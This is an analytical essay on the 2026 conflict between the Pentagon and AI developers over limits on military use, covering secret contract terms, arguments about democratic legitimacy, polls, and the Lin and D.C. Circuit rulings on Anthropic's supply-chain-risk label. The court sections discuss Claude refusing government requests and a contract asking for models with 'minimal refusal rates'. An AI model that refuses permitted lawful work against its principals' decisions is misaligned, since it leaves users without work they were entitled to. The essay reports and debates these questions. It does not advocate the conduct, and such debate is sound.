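Google's employees protested again when news of the deal leaked. Nearly 600 signed an open letter, and the number later reached about 1,000, but managers told staff that the company "proudly" works with the military. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs had weakened workers across the industry. Google still turns down some military work. In February it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. Google can still choose which weapons it helps build, but it gave up most of its say over how the Pentagon uses Gemini, its general-purpose model.

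xAI signed before OpenAI did and has published no terms. Jeremy Lewin, a senior State Department official, said that both companies had accepted the compromise that Anthropic rejected, with references to existing legal authorities and "certain mutually agreed upon safety mechanisms", according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal*, on the other hand, describes xAI's agreement as one with few restrictions. Both descriptions could be accurate if OpenAI's contract also restricts very little.

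On 1 May the War Department announced agreements with eight companies in a press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. The companies were SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Several of them mainly supply chips or cloud computing, and Reflection had not yet publicly released a model. The release gave no terms beyond "lawful operational use".

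| Supplier | Permitted use | Limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons | Control of safety settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Mostly tied to existing law and policy, with added wording on bought data | OpenAI, by its own account |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose | Reported "should not be used for" wording | Google, but it must make changes on request |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Lawful operational use | Existing legal authorities, according to Lewin; text secret | Secret |
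| Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle | Lawful operational use | Secret | Secret |

The Pentagon further expanded its dealings with OpenAI on 31 August, when it approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work after months of security testing, as Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*.

### Terms that voters and Congress cannot read

In September, after a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act, the Pentagon released more than 400 additional pages of paperwork, many heavily redacted. The Intercept described them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright.) OpenAI's amendment of 27 February provides for company engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. The government completely blacked out a section headed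 "System Oversight", so the public cannot see what the two sides agreed about oversight. The government had not yet produced the equivalent classified-network papers for Google and xAI.

One disputed document shows how hard it is to check a company's account. It describes "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security work that have "minimal refusal rates", which seems to conflict with OpenAI's promise not to supply models with their guardrails off. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the final, signed version, then withdrew the confirmation and later called it a mistake, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI says it rejected the phrase in a draft, and the Pentagon says the phrase appears in none of its active contracts with the company. They may well be right, but neither had given The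 Intercept the correct version when it published its report, and the government had redacted the corresponding section of the 27 February agreement.

The papers also show that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI agreed in their 2025 contracts to give the Pentagon paid advice, commenting on its AI strategy and forecasting the risks of coming models, including their own. Developers are well placed to do this because they see new models first. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, calls the arrangement a conflict of interest and wants independent assessments instead. She also told The Intercept that the companies' forecasts so far have had little supporting evidence and have favoured risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. Officials could use both kinds of advice, but without independent assessments they would have little to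 compare the companies' forecasts with.

Members of Congress have had trouble seeing the contracts too. In a letter to Hegseth on 6 July, Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, complained that the Pentagon had provided no details beyond "lawful operational use", despite earlier requests. She asked for the full terms of all eight agreements, including whether they were identical and whether any company had received terms that the Pentagon refused to offer Anthropic. She also asked how the Pentagon tests the accuracy of different models, since in its press release it had measured success only by how many people used them. A single senator cannot compel the Pentagon to answer these questions.

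Some secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy who knew exactly which requests a model refuses might exploit the gaps, and companies have trade secrets to protect. These reasons are much weaker for a rule about spying on Americans, who can't judge whether the rule protects them unless they can read it. Officials could also show classified terms to congressional committees, as they shared atomic secrets with the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy after 1946.

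Tillipman calls the current arrangement "regulation by contract". Unlike a statute, which stays in force until Congress changes it, a contract binds only its parties, who can change it whenever they agree. In March, Altman and Michael rewrote a rule on surveillance of Americans over a few days, under pressure from customers and employees. They probably improved it, but OpenAI and the Pentagon could weaken it just as quickly, and the public might find out only if one of them announced the change or another lawsuit led to the documents' release.

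## Is it undemocratic for a company to limit military use of its product?

Altman and Michael rewrote the rule on surveillance in March, and neither voters nor Congress had any part in it. Some of Anthropic's critics think companies shouldn't have a part in such rules either, because a supplier that limits what the armed forces may do with its product is making a decision that belongs to elected officials.

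### The charge

Palmer Luckey, who founded the military contractor Anduril, argued on X that the dispute came down to whether people believe in democracy. Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* quotes him asking whether "our elected leaders, or corporate executives" should regulate the military. He thinks even a mild limit gives the supplier too much say, because someone has to interpret it. *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* (Wiblin, 2026) discusses one of his examples, a term that forbids targeting innocent civilians.

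Suppose a driver delivers fuel to a militia every night. International law generally protects civilians unless they take a direct part in the fighting, and lawyers could disagree about whether this driver does. Suppose also that the Pentagon uses an AI model to plan a strike on him, under a contract that forbids targeting civilians. If the supplier defines "civilian" more broadly than the Pentagon's lawyers do, it gets a say in whether he is killed. Luckey sees the same problem with a ban on autonomous weapons that exempts defensive ones. The US government may consider a carrier group off another country's coast defensive when people in that country consider it offensive.

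If military lawyers make the wrong decision about the driver, voters can punish the party of the president those lawyers work for, but they cannot vote out Anthropic's chief executive. Altman made a similar point while renegotiating OpenAI's own deal. According to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026), he put "a democratically elected government" above "unelected private companies" and said he was terrified of AI companies acting as if they had more power than the government.

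Luckey and Altman both sell to the Pentagon, but their argument doesn't depend on who makes it. They assume that limits on military force are public decisions, and that only people voters can remove should make them. A supplier that restricts how its product is used takes part in such a decision, even though voters can't remove it. They also assume, without saying so, that Hegseth was acting for the voters when he demanded "any lawful use".

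Luckey has also made a broader claim that is much harder to defend. In an interview quoted in *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (Angelo, 2026), he said that defence companies that restrict whom they work with more than the law requires want a "corporatocracy", and he criticised Google for leaving Project Maven. On this view, even declining a contract is undemocratic. Luckey argues that the government already tells him whom he may sell to. But the power to forbid a sale to a foreign country doesn't give the government a right to make a company sell to the Pentagon.

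Altman doesn't fully accept his own principle. He promised that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, because "it violates the Constitution". A company executive would then be deciding what the Constitution means, possibly against Congress. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says ‘Government Should Be More Powerful Than Corporations.’ Which Government?* adds that OpenAI operates in almost every country. Canada also has an elected government, and Altman's principle doesn't settle what the company should do if Canada and the United States make conflicting demands.

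### Thompson's argument and the comparison with nuclear weapons

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, agrees with Luckey but calls his own argument "much more basic and brutal". In January 2026, Amodei said that selling advanced AI chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Thompson takes the comparison literally. Nuclear weapons make a country much harder to attack, so whoever controls them limits what the United States can do. If AI will be as powerful, he argues, a company that builds it and insists on deciding how the military uses it is building a rival centre of power. He concludes that Anthropic must accept a subordinate position or expect the government to destroy it or remove Amodei. He concedes that current models are not yet powerful enough to rival the US military.

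The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz illustrates the worry with a thought experiment in *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*. A private company, McBombalds, sells the government an atomic bomb with a switch that disarms it near any population centre. The company also keeps bombs of its own, whose switches it can turn off. Most people would probably agree that no government could accept this arrangement. But much of the alarm comes from the private arsenal and the automatic switch, whereas Anthropic's two restrictions were terms in a contract. Claude's training could also make it refuse some requests, a little like the bomb's switch, but the Pentagon could test for such refusals in advance.

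Thompson's argument can be read as a prediction about what governments will do or as a justification for doing it. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, accepts that the prediction may be largely right but thinks Thompson moves from predicting coercion to justifying it. A government's power to crush a company doesn't make it right to do so. To justify coercion, Thompson also needs to claim that such power is better held by elected governments than by private executives. He does believe this, but it is the same argument Luckey makes, and it would justify only the coercion needed to keep elected officials in charge.

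The ambiguity may explain why two journalists read the same passage differently. Nilay Patel called it a "full-throated case for fascism", according to Gruber (2026), who writes the blog Daring Fireball. Gruber himself read it as a case against rule by corporations.

The events of February 2026 don't support Thompson's prediction very well either. Wiblin argues that a government afraid of private AI power would have dealt with the whole industry, proposed legislation, worried about designs leaking to China and tried to keep AI researchers on its side. The actual government punished one company and signed with others. OpenAI and xAI kept their models and staff when they accepted looser terms, so either could later become a rival centre of power. Thompson could still turn out to be right if models become much more powerful, but a fight over contract terms is weak evidence that the process he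 predicts has begun.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is also a poor guide to policy. Generative AI, unlike an atomic bomb, can be used for office work, and Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026) lists financial systems, human resources and procurement among its military uses. The Pentagon can also buy comparable models from several companies. And when the United States decided that atomic energy was too dangerous for private hands, Congress debated and passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which applied to everyone. The economics writer Noah Smith raises the question of a similar approach to AI in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* If the comparison holds, it supports a law for every frontier AI company and gives little reason to single out the one that asked for two restrictions.

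Anthropic has little ground to complain when officials refuse to treat it like an ordinary software company, because its chief executive has compared AI chips to nuclear weapons. The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, argues that the AI safety movement's nuclear-style warnings gave the Pentagon arguments to use against the company.

### Is refusing to sell a way of ruling?

Wiblin's main reply to Luckey rejects the premise that a company takes part in governing when it restricts how its product is used. Democracy requires that the public choose its leaders and that those leaders decide on national security, but in Wiblin's view it doesn't require anyone to supply whatever the government wants on the government's terms. After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon could still pursue any lawful surveillance programme with other software.

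This reply leaves the government free to end the contract, and Wiblin grants that Luckey's practical worry might be a good reason to do so. The guest in The New York Times' *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic* similarly agreed with the administration that Amodei should not decide when autonomous weapons are ready, but objected to the government doing anything beyond cancelling the contract.

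The best answer to Wiblin is that an embedded supplier has far more leverage than an ordinary seller. If a caterer refuses to serve a base, the military can hire another, but the Pentagon needed months to replace Claude. Until then, it could only obey Anthropic's restrictions or break its contract.

Wiblin responds that Anthropic's contract did not let it cut the military off suddenly, even if it strongly objected to a particular use. That addresses the most frightening case but not slower pressure, such as withholding the next model or demanding new terms at renewal. Still, the Pentagon had created much of that leverage itself by relying on one supplier.

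Luckey's point about vague words also applies to the clause he prefers, because someone has to decide what "lawful" means, just as someone has to decide who is a civilian. Luckey can say that the Pentagon's lawyers, who usually decide first, at least answer to an elected president. That is a real advantage, though a smaller one when voters never learn what the lawyers decided.

Wiblin also argues that forcing people to work on projects they oppose is a mark of undemocratic states such as China and North Korea. The point was relevant because Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic train a version of Claude that would obey military orders, as reported in The Argument's *Anthropic is somehow both too dangerous to allow and essential*. But democracies compel people too. The United States drafted soldiers until 1973, and Congress passed the Defense Production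 Act. A democracy's draft differs from an undemocratic state's in that legislators vote for it, it applies under general rules, and people can challenge it in court. An improvised threat against one company has fewer of these safeguards. Anthropic also deserves less sympathy than a drafted person would, because its engineers could have resigned.

### Whether the Pentagon spoke for the voters

Another reply disputes the unstated premise that the government's demand was a democratic decision. Congress had passed no law requiring AI companies to accept "any lawful use". An appointed secretary imposed that clause by memorandum. Gruber remarked that Congress was absent from the whole dispute, even from the adoption of the name "Department of War", though only Congress can legally rename the department.

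Defenders of the Pentagon can answer with good reason that an elected President appointed Hegseth, the Senate confirmed him, and Congress leaves most contract terms to the executive. A contract term allowing "any lawful use" also defers to Congress in a way, because any limit Congress enacts applies automatically. Thompson makes this point when he asks what standard should decide what is allowed, "if not laws, which are passed by an elected Congress".

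Thompson weakens the argument himself. He describes the NSA as "aggressive and creative" in reading surveillance law and says one might have hoped that telecom companies would take a stand as Anthropic did. He also observes that many apparent protections against surveillance existed only because surveillance took effort, which AI removes. If so, Congress never chose to allow what AI now makes easy, and its silence gives the government little mandate, though it gives Anthropic none.

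Wiblin argues that a defence secretary who trusts her own judgment might still welcome a contractual limit, because it could restrain a less scrupulous successor. Something like this happened with Claude. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, told the Hoover Institution that the Pentagon first agreed to a contract for classified use in the summer of 2024, under President Biden. The Trump administration inherited that relationship and extended it in 2025 before deciding that the terms were unacceptable.

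Elections exist partly so that a new government can undo what the last one did. A secretary who uses a private contract to bind her successor is trying to make policy outlast the voters' support for it. Laws also bind later officials, but Congress can repeal them in public. The contract didn't bind Hegseth for long, but he had to demand openly that the limits be removed, so the public learned that the Pentagon wanted them gone. Alerting voters without preventing their government from acting seems to me the most defensible use of such a clause.

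### The charge of hypocrisy

Many of Anthropic's supporters had spent years asking for government oversight of AI. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen accused them of inconsistency, writing on X that everyone who had favoured government control of AI now opposed it. Wiblin, who had asked for oversight too, replied that it matters what the government does with its control. For example, someone can support a fire chief's power to close streets without supporting a chief who closes them to collect bribes.

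That answers Andreessen's version of the argument, but not a stronger one. If frontier AI is too important to leave to private companies, as Wiblin has long argued, it is odd to let Anthropic set the rule on domestic surveillance. Wiblin partly concedes the tension. He compares it to believing that cities should decide on zoning while opposing a mayor who blocks new housing, and says that people may weigh a good process against a bad outcome. They may, but someone who respects a process only when they like its results can't appeal to that process when criticising others.

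A supporter of regulation can avoid the problem by asking for the same process in every case. Public rules that Congress debates and courts can review are a different kind of government control from a secret contract backed by threats. But the supporter also has to accept a law allowing uses of AI that Anthropic would refuse. Opponents of regulation have a similar problem if they called safety rules government overreach and then cheered the Pentagon's ultimatum.

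### Putting the limits in public law

Several critics refused to take a side. In *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders expect the Pentagon to maximise its fighting power within the law and Anthropic to build its customers' trust. They don't think the public should assume that either is acting in the public's interest. They argue that people who find mass surveillance or autonomous warfare unacceptable should get laws passed against it, and that those who dislike how the government treated Anthropic should strengthen the legal protections in procurement.

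A company's voluntary limits on military use are unstable because the company can change its mind. Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons lasted less than seven years. Olivier Sylvain, a law professor and former adviser at the Federal Trade Commission, admires Anthropic's refusal but has watched many companies drop their principles when their financial incentives changed. In *I've been studying Big Tech for a long time* (Sylvain, 2026), he warns of a future in which a company's terms of service are the nearest thing to a constitution for AI. Policies left to an official's discretion are no more stable, since a new secretary can reverse them with a signature.

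Strover (2026), in *The Anthropic Pentagon Standoff and the Limits of Corporate Ethics*, also sees no hero in the dispute. She points out that Anthropic had already integrated Claude with products from Palantir, which is deeply involved in surveillance. But she doubts that regulation alone is enough. Only one senator, Russ Feingold, voted against the Patriot Act of 2001, which expanded surveillance in response to an emergency. Legislators can therefore remove the protections that critics want from them, and a law doesn't help much if officials interpret it in secret.

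Chatham House described the dispute as a sign of gridlock in AI governance, and a company negotiating in February 2026 could not wait for Congress to pass a law. Its least bad choice may have been to keep a narrow restriction, explain it publicly and promise to give way to any later law on the subject. Anthropic did the first two. Promising to give way as well would have been the best answer to Luckey, because it would have left the final decision with legislators whom voters can remove.

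### What Americans told pollsters

Wiblin also argued that the public wanted the restrictions. He relied on a poll by The Economist/YouGov (2026) that asked people which of two statements came closer to their view. Two other pollsters asked the question differently. Morning Consult ran its *Flash Survey* (2026) just before the break between the Pentagon and Anthropic, and Change Research ran *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) just after it.

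| Poll | Sample | Answer favouring the company | Answer favouring the military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult, 25 February 2026 | 1,976 adults, ±2 points | 53%: AI companies should be allowed to restrict use, including for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons | 29%: companies should have to give the military full access to ensure national security |
| The Economist/YouGov, 6–9 March 2026 | 1,563 adult citizens, ±3.4 points | 44%: companies "should be able to restrict" how the military uses their tools | 25%: the military should be able to use AI tools "any way it wants" |
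| Change Research, 8–12 March 2026 | 1,541 registered voters, ±2.6 points | 42%: the company should decide, whatever the military wants | 17%: the military should be able to use any important US technology |

In all three polls more people sided with the company, but only Morning Consult found a majority. In the Economist/YouGov poll 32% were not sure, and in the Change Research poll 23% wanted the two sides to work out a compromise. The Economist/YouGov wording probably helped the company, because "any way it wants" sounds much worse than any lawful use, which is what the Pentagon asked for. That poll did not offer limits set by Congress as an option, although several people who chose "something else" in the Change Research poll asked for congressional rules.

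Opinion differed widely by party. YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit how US* (2026) reports that Democrats favoured the companies by 64% to 10%, while Republicans favoured the military by 47% to 24%. Two weeks earlier, 43% of Republicans had told Morning Consult that companies should be allowed to set limits. The polls worded their questions differently, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but President Trump had attacked Anthropic in between and some Republicans may have followed him. In the Morning Consult survey, 56% of respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute.

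People agreed much more about the limits than about who should set them. Morning Consult found that 79% wanted a human to make the final decision before any use of lethal force, including 81% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans. In another Morning Consult poll, which Rocco reported for an advocacy group in *New Poll* (2026), 75% said that decisions to use lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment. Views on surveillance depended more on the wording of the question. A majority told Morning Consult that AI-powered mass surveillance was too dangerous, but Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found Americans split 45% to 44% on military use of AI in "surveillance for security purposes".

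Later polls suggest that support for company limits doesn't come from trust in companies. In May, 78% of adults told CBS News (2026) that AI companies were trying to give themselves more power, and about two-thirds doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI. By the end of September, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted to require companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, according to Quinnipiac University's later release, also titled *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

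These results count against the claim that Anthropic defied the will of the people, but they don't give Anthropic authority to set military policy. In the same Economist/YouGov poll, 55% disapproved of how Trump was doing his job and 56% thought he should have asked Congress before striking Iran, yet he remained commander-in-chief. Officials get their authority from elections and laws, and voters can hold them responsible for a failed operation, whereas nobody can hold 1,563 survey respondents responsible. Public approval doesn't make a policy lawful either. Strover cites a biography of J. Edgar Hoover which argues that the public largely accepted his FBI's surveillance, much of it unwarranted. Polls are most useful to legislators, who can see from these that a law requiring human judgment over lethal force would be popular in both parties.

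### A test for supplier limits

The charge that a particular limit is undemocratic is weakest when the limit binds only the company's own conduct, the government can buy the same thing elsewhere, and the company cannot withdraw in the middle of an operation.

Google's decision to leave the drone swarm contest in February 2026 passes easily because Google declined to build something, other companies could compete, and no operation depended on its work. The imaginary bomb from McBombalds fails badly because the company controls how the weapon behaves after delivery, nobody else seems to sell one, and the switch can disarm it during an attack.

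Anthropic's restrictions went further than refusing to build something, because they governed what the Pentagon did with Claude after delivery. But they left the Pentagon free to do the same things with other tools. A term that barred a customer from using autonomous weapons made by anyone would have been much harder to defend. The Pentagon could not quickly buy a replacement in February, but by May it had several to choose from. It could lose those alternatives if all the leading developers adopted the same restriction, and the government would then need legislation to get around a private rule.

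Anthropic does better on withdrawal than its critics assumed, because it could not switch off a deployed model. The battlefield phone calls that Michael described would have done worse. OpenAI's arrangement might also do worse if the company can update its filters on a running system, even though Altman publicly deferred to elected government.

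## Two courts on who may judge the security risk

People argued publicly about whether Anthropic or the government should set limits on military AI, but the courts had to decide whether the Pentagon broke the law when it designated the company a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal trial judge in California ruled that it had, and in September the D.C. Circuit ruled under a different statute that it hadn't.

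### Why there were two cases

Anthropic received two letters from the Pentagon on 4 March, each citing a different law, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Congress passed one of them, now Section 3252, in 2010 because it feared that a globalised technology industry had left military networks open to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The government has rarely used the other, broader law, FASCSA, according to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*.

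Both laws required Hegseth to find in writing that excluding Anthropic was necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures weren't reasonably available, but their other requirements differ.

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who might do harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
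| With what effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" its operation | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its operation |
| Who must hear of it | Committees of Congress, with an account of the milder measures considered | The supplier, before the decision unless an urgent security interest requires delay |
| Which court reviews it | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

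Anthropic therefore had to sue in both places. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the Section 3252 designation and the orders Trump and Hegseth had posted online. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

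### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gave her final ruling on 27 August. She decided the case without a trial because the government did not dispute the main facts.

Lin's most serious finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for what officials did. The government then had to show that it would have done the same anyway. She found the motive in the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen.

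The government answered that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term without speaking publicly. Lin didn't accept this, because the restrictions had been in place for two years and nobody at the Pentagon had mentioned a supply chain risk until newspapers reported the dispute. The government's lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract allowed. Lin concluded that accepting "any lawful use" in February would not have protected the company.

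At the hearing, a government lawyer would not answer yes or no when asked whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the President.

Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in Section 3252. She read that law as aimed at covert acts by an adversary, but Anthropic had argued openly about its terms. Officials had shown no "articulable basis" for thinking it would sabotage its own model. Their remaining fear, a tampered update, applied to many of the Pentagon's technology suppliers.

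The Pentagon had also skipped steps. Hegseth stated that milder measures were unavailable, but nothing in the file showed that anyone had considered them. His six identical letters to congressional committees lacked the discussion of alternatives that the law requires. The risk assessment came from the wrong official. The government called these errors harmless, meaning the result would have been the same without them. Lin replied that she could not presume this, since Hegseth might have changed his mind with better information and Congress might have asked questions. With a chance to reply beforehand, Anthropic could also have corrected the mistaken claim that it could switch Claude off.

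She held that Anthropic was entitled to have the Section 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with the company set aside. She also found that a permanent injunction was justified to stop agencies from carrying out the President's order. She rejected one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

The Pentagon could still end its contracts with Anthropic and buy from someone else. The government said that this wasn't enough, because Claude could still reach military systems inside a contractor's product. That is a sensible worry about software like Maven, where Claude came through Palantir. But Michael had not given this reason in his memorandum, and Lin thought ordinary purchasing rules could deal with subcontractors.

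Thayer, who had filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, opposed the ruling but agreed with Lin that invoking "national security" must not end judicial review.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Four weeks later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

They began with the definition of risk. Anthropic argued that Congress had written FASCSA to stop hostile states and other bad actors, so the government had to show some ill intent. The majority disagreed. As CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) reports, it took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition requires a bad motive. The majority said that the test was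 "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". (CCIA is a technology trade association that had filed a brief on Anthropic's side.)

There is a good practical case for ignoring motive. If a model refuses to analyse a missile site while troops are waiting, the troops are in the same danger whether its developer acted from conscience or spite. Officials and judges can also observe a refusal much more easily than they can establish what executives intended.

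In applying the definition to Claude, the majority relied on the limits and values that Anthropic trains into the model. Anthropic can set those limits anew each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can only test the result. At the hearing in May, Rao had called the model "a fundamental black box", and Katsas had worried that it was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The majority also cited Claude's past refusals of government requests, and a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation, which had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work as intended.

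This reasoning applies even if Anthropic can't shut down a deployed model. The company had proved in California that it couldn't access or change a model after deployment, but on the majority's reading it had already "manipulated" Claude before delivering it.

Anthropic also complained that it had received no warning. FASCSA normally requires notice and a chance to respond before an exclusion, but an agency head may delay both for an urgent security interest. The majority found that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given it a fair chance to object. The war with Iran was only days old, which supports the claim of urgency, but the Pentagon's decision to allow up to 180 days for removing Claude does not.

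On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term that officials considered essential, not because it favoured more regulation of AI. In their April order, printed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the same judges had already called the refusal the "impetus" for the decision. A buyer may normally turn away a seller who rejects its terms, even if the seller has strong opinions.

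The findings on risk and on speech are hard to reconcile. If the danger was the values trained into Claude, signing on 27 February would not have removed them. If the refused term was the cause, the Pentagon was apparently ready to accept a model with those values from a company that signed. The majority's best answer is probably that a supplier who promises "any lawful use" has a legal duty to deliver a model that performs, and a reason to train it to do so.

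The majority accepted that new military technology carries risks on both sides. But it wrote that "in our Republic" the President and the Secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, had said at the hearing, "To me this is just a spectacular overreach by the department," according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). She said she saw no evidence of malice, despite what she called Michael's best efforts.

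Her dissent focused on what Congress meant by a supply chain risk. According to CCIA, she concluded that FASCSA was about "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". A company that writes its limits into a contract and defends them on television is not using deceptive means.

The wording of FASCSA partly supports each side. Congress put "maliciously" before one verb in the list and left it off "extract data" and "manipulate", which suggests that those acts don't require malice. But "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that starts with sabotage, and judges often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering more of the same kind of thing. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described different threats.

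The dictionary reading is also very broad, because every software maker skilfully arranges its product and almost every licensor declines to allow something. Henderson warned that, under this definition, a supplier that can enforce a restriction the Pentagon finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation.

OpenAI could be the next such supplier. If one of its filters blocked a lawful request and OpenAI refused to change the filter, the Pentagon could call that a supply chain risk without accusing it of bad faith. Google would be safer because it agreed to adjust its settings on request.

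A defender of the majority could say that FASCSA still protects suppliers, since the Pentagon must show that an exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would work. How much this protects suppliers depends on how closely judges examine the Pentagon's claims. In California, the government's only evidence on milder measures was a statement that there were none.

### Where the rulings conflict

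The two courts could both be right about the definition of risk, because they applied different statutes. Under Section 3252, Lin had to decide whether Anthropic was an "adversary" that might "subvert" a system. The D.C. Circuit had to decide under FASCSA whether "any person" might "manipulate" a product, and a company can meet that definition without meeting Section 3252's.

The two courts also reviewed different actions. Lin considered Trump's and Hegseth's posts, which contained most of the angry language and reached far beyond the Pentagon's own systems, while the D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion under FASCSA.

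The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile. Hegseth signed both designations on the same day, after the same dispute. Lin found that he acted because of Anthropic's public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit found that he acted because of a refused contract term. The courts may disagree partly because they described Anthropic's speech differently. In summarising its decision, the D.C. Circuit majority referred to Anthropic's support for AI regulation. Lin looked at Anthropic's public statements about the contract dispute, which Michael had cited as a reason for distrust.

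The two courts also disagreed about notice. Lin relied on a D.C. Circuit ruling, issued nine days before hers, about the Pentagon's decision to list a firm called Hesai as a Chinese military company. By her account, the court held that the government must disclose its unclassified evidence and hear a reply before attaching such a label, unless it shows a particular need for speed. In Anthropic's case, the D.C. Circuit accepted notice given afterwards. FASCSA's exception for urgent cases may explain the difference, but a statute cannot excuse the government from the Constitution, as Lin pointed out about Section 3252.

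The courts described some events differently. The D.C. Circuit counted the "dispute" over the overseas operation in the Pentagon's favour. In Lin's account, it was one executive's question, which Amodei had settled before Hegseth made the designation.

Both rulings can be in effect at the same time. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and lets defence contractors use Claude in work unrelated to the military. The D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves Claude barred from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work on them.

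### Whether the Pentagon had earned deference

The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that national security assessments call for "more deference". Lin agreed that the government was owed deference on such questions, but held that she still had to check whether the claim had a basis.

A common defence of judicial deference is that officials know more about threats than judges do. The Pentagon does know how a tool's failure during an operation harms a unit, and a judge would be foolish to second-guess that. It showed much less expertise on whether Anthropic was likely to cause such a failure. Michael's memorandum was wrong about the off-switch. The only other analysis in the file was a vendor's preliminary report, dated two days after Hegseth's ultimatum, and Lin found no evidence in it of the alleged risks.

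The majority in Washington relied on simpler facts, chiefly that Claude refuses some requests. Anthropic admits this, so establishing it required no special knowledge. The parties disputed whether such refusals are what Congress meant by a supply chain risk. That is a question of law, on which judges are the experts and the Pentagon has no advantage.

The other common defence of deference is that officials are accountable to voters, who cannot remove federal judges because they serve for life. This supports deferring to officials on how much risk to accept, which in the threshold formula means how heavily to weigh a loss L. It gives no special reason to believe their estimate of the chance p that the loss will happen, since winning an election doesn't make a factual estimate more accurate.

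Trump and Hegseth took public responsibility for the decision by announcing it under their own names. But the reasons they gave the public were mostly about arrogance and ideology, while their lawyers told the California court about poisoned models. Voters can't properly judge a decision when the government gives them different reasons from the ones it gives the courts.

Members of Congress are elected too, and they set the conditions for using these powers. Section 3252 requires the secretary to tell them which milder measures he considered, so that they can object. Hegseth's letters left that out. A judge who enforces the requirement makes an appointed official answer to the people the voters elected, so she isn't overriding the voters.

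Judges can check much of this without understanding neural networks. They can compare dates and see that the announcement came before the analysis. They can ask whether the right official signed and whether the government answered the other side's evidence. They can notice when an explanation changes, as Michael's did between two sworn statements a week apart in March. They can also ask whether the measure fits the danger, since Trump's order applied even to the federal housing finance regulator, which does not plan military operations.

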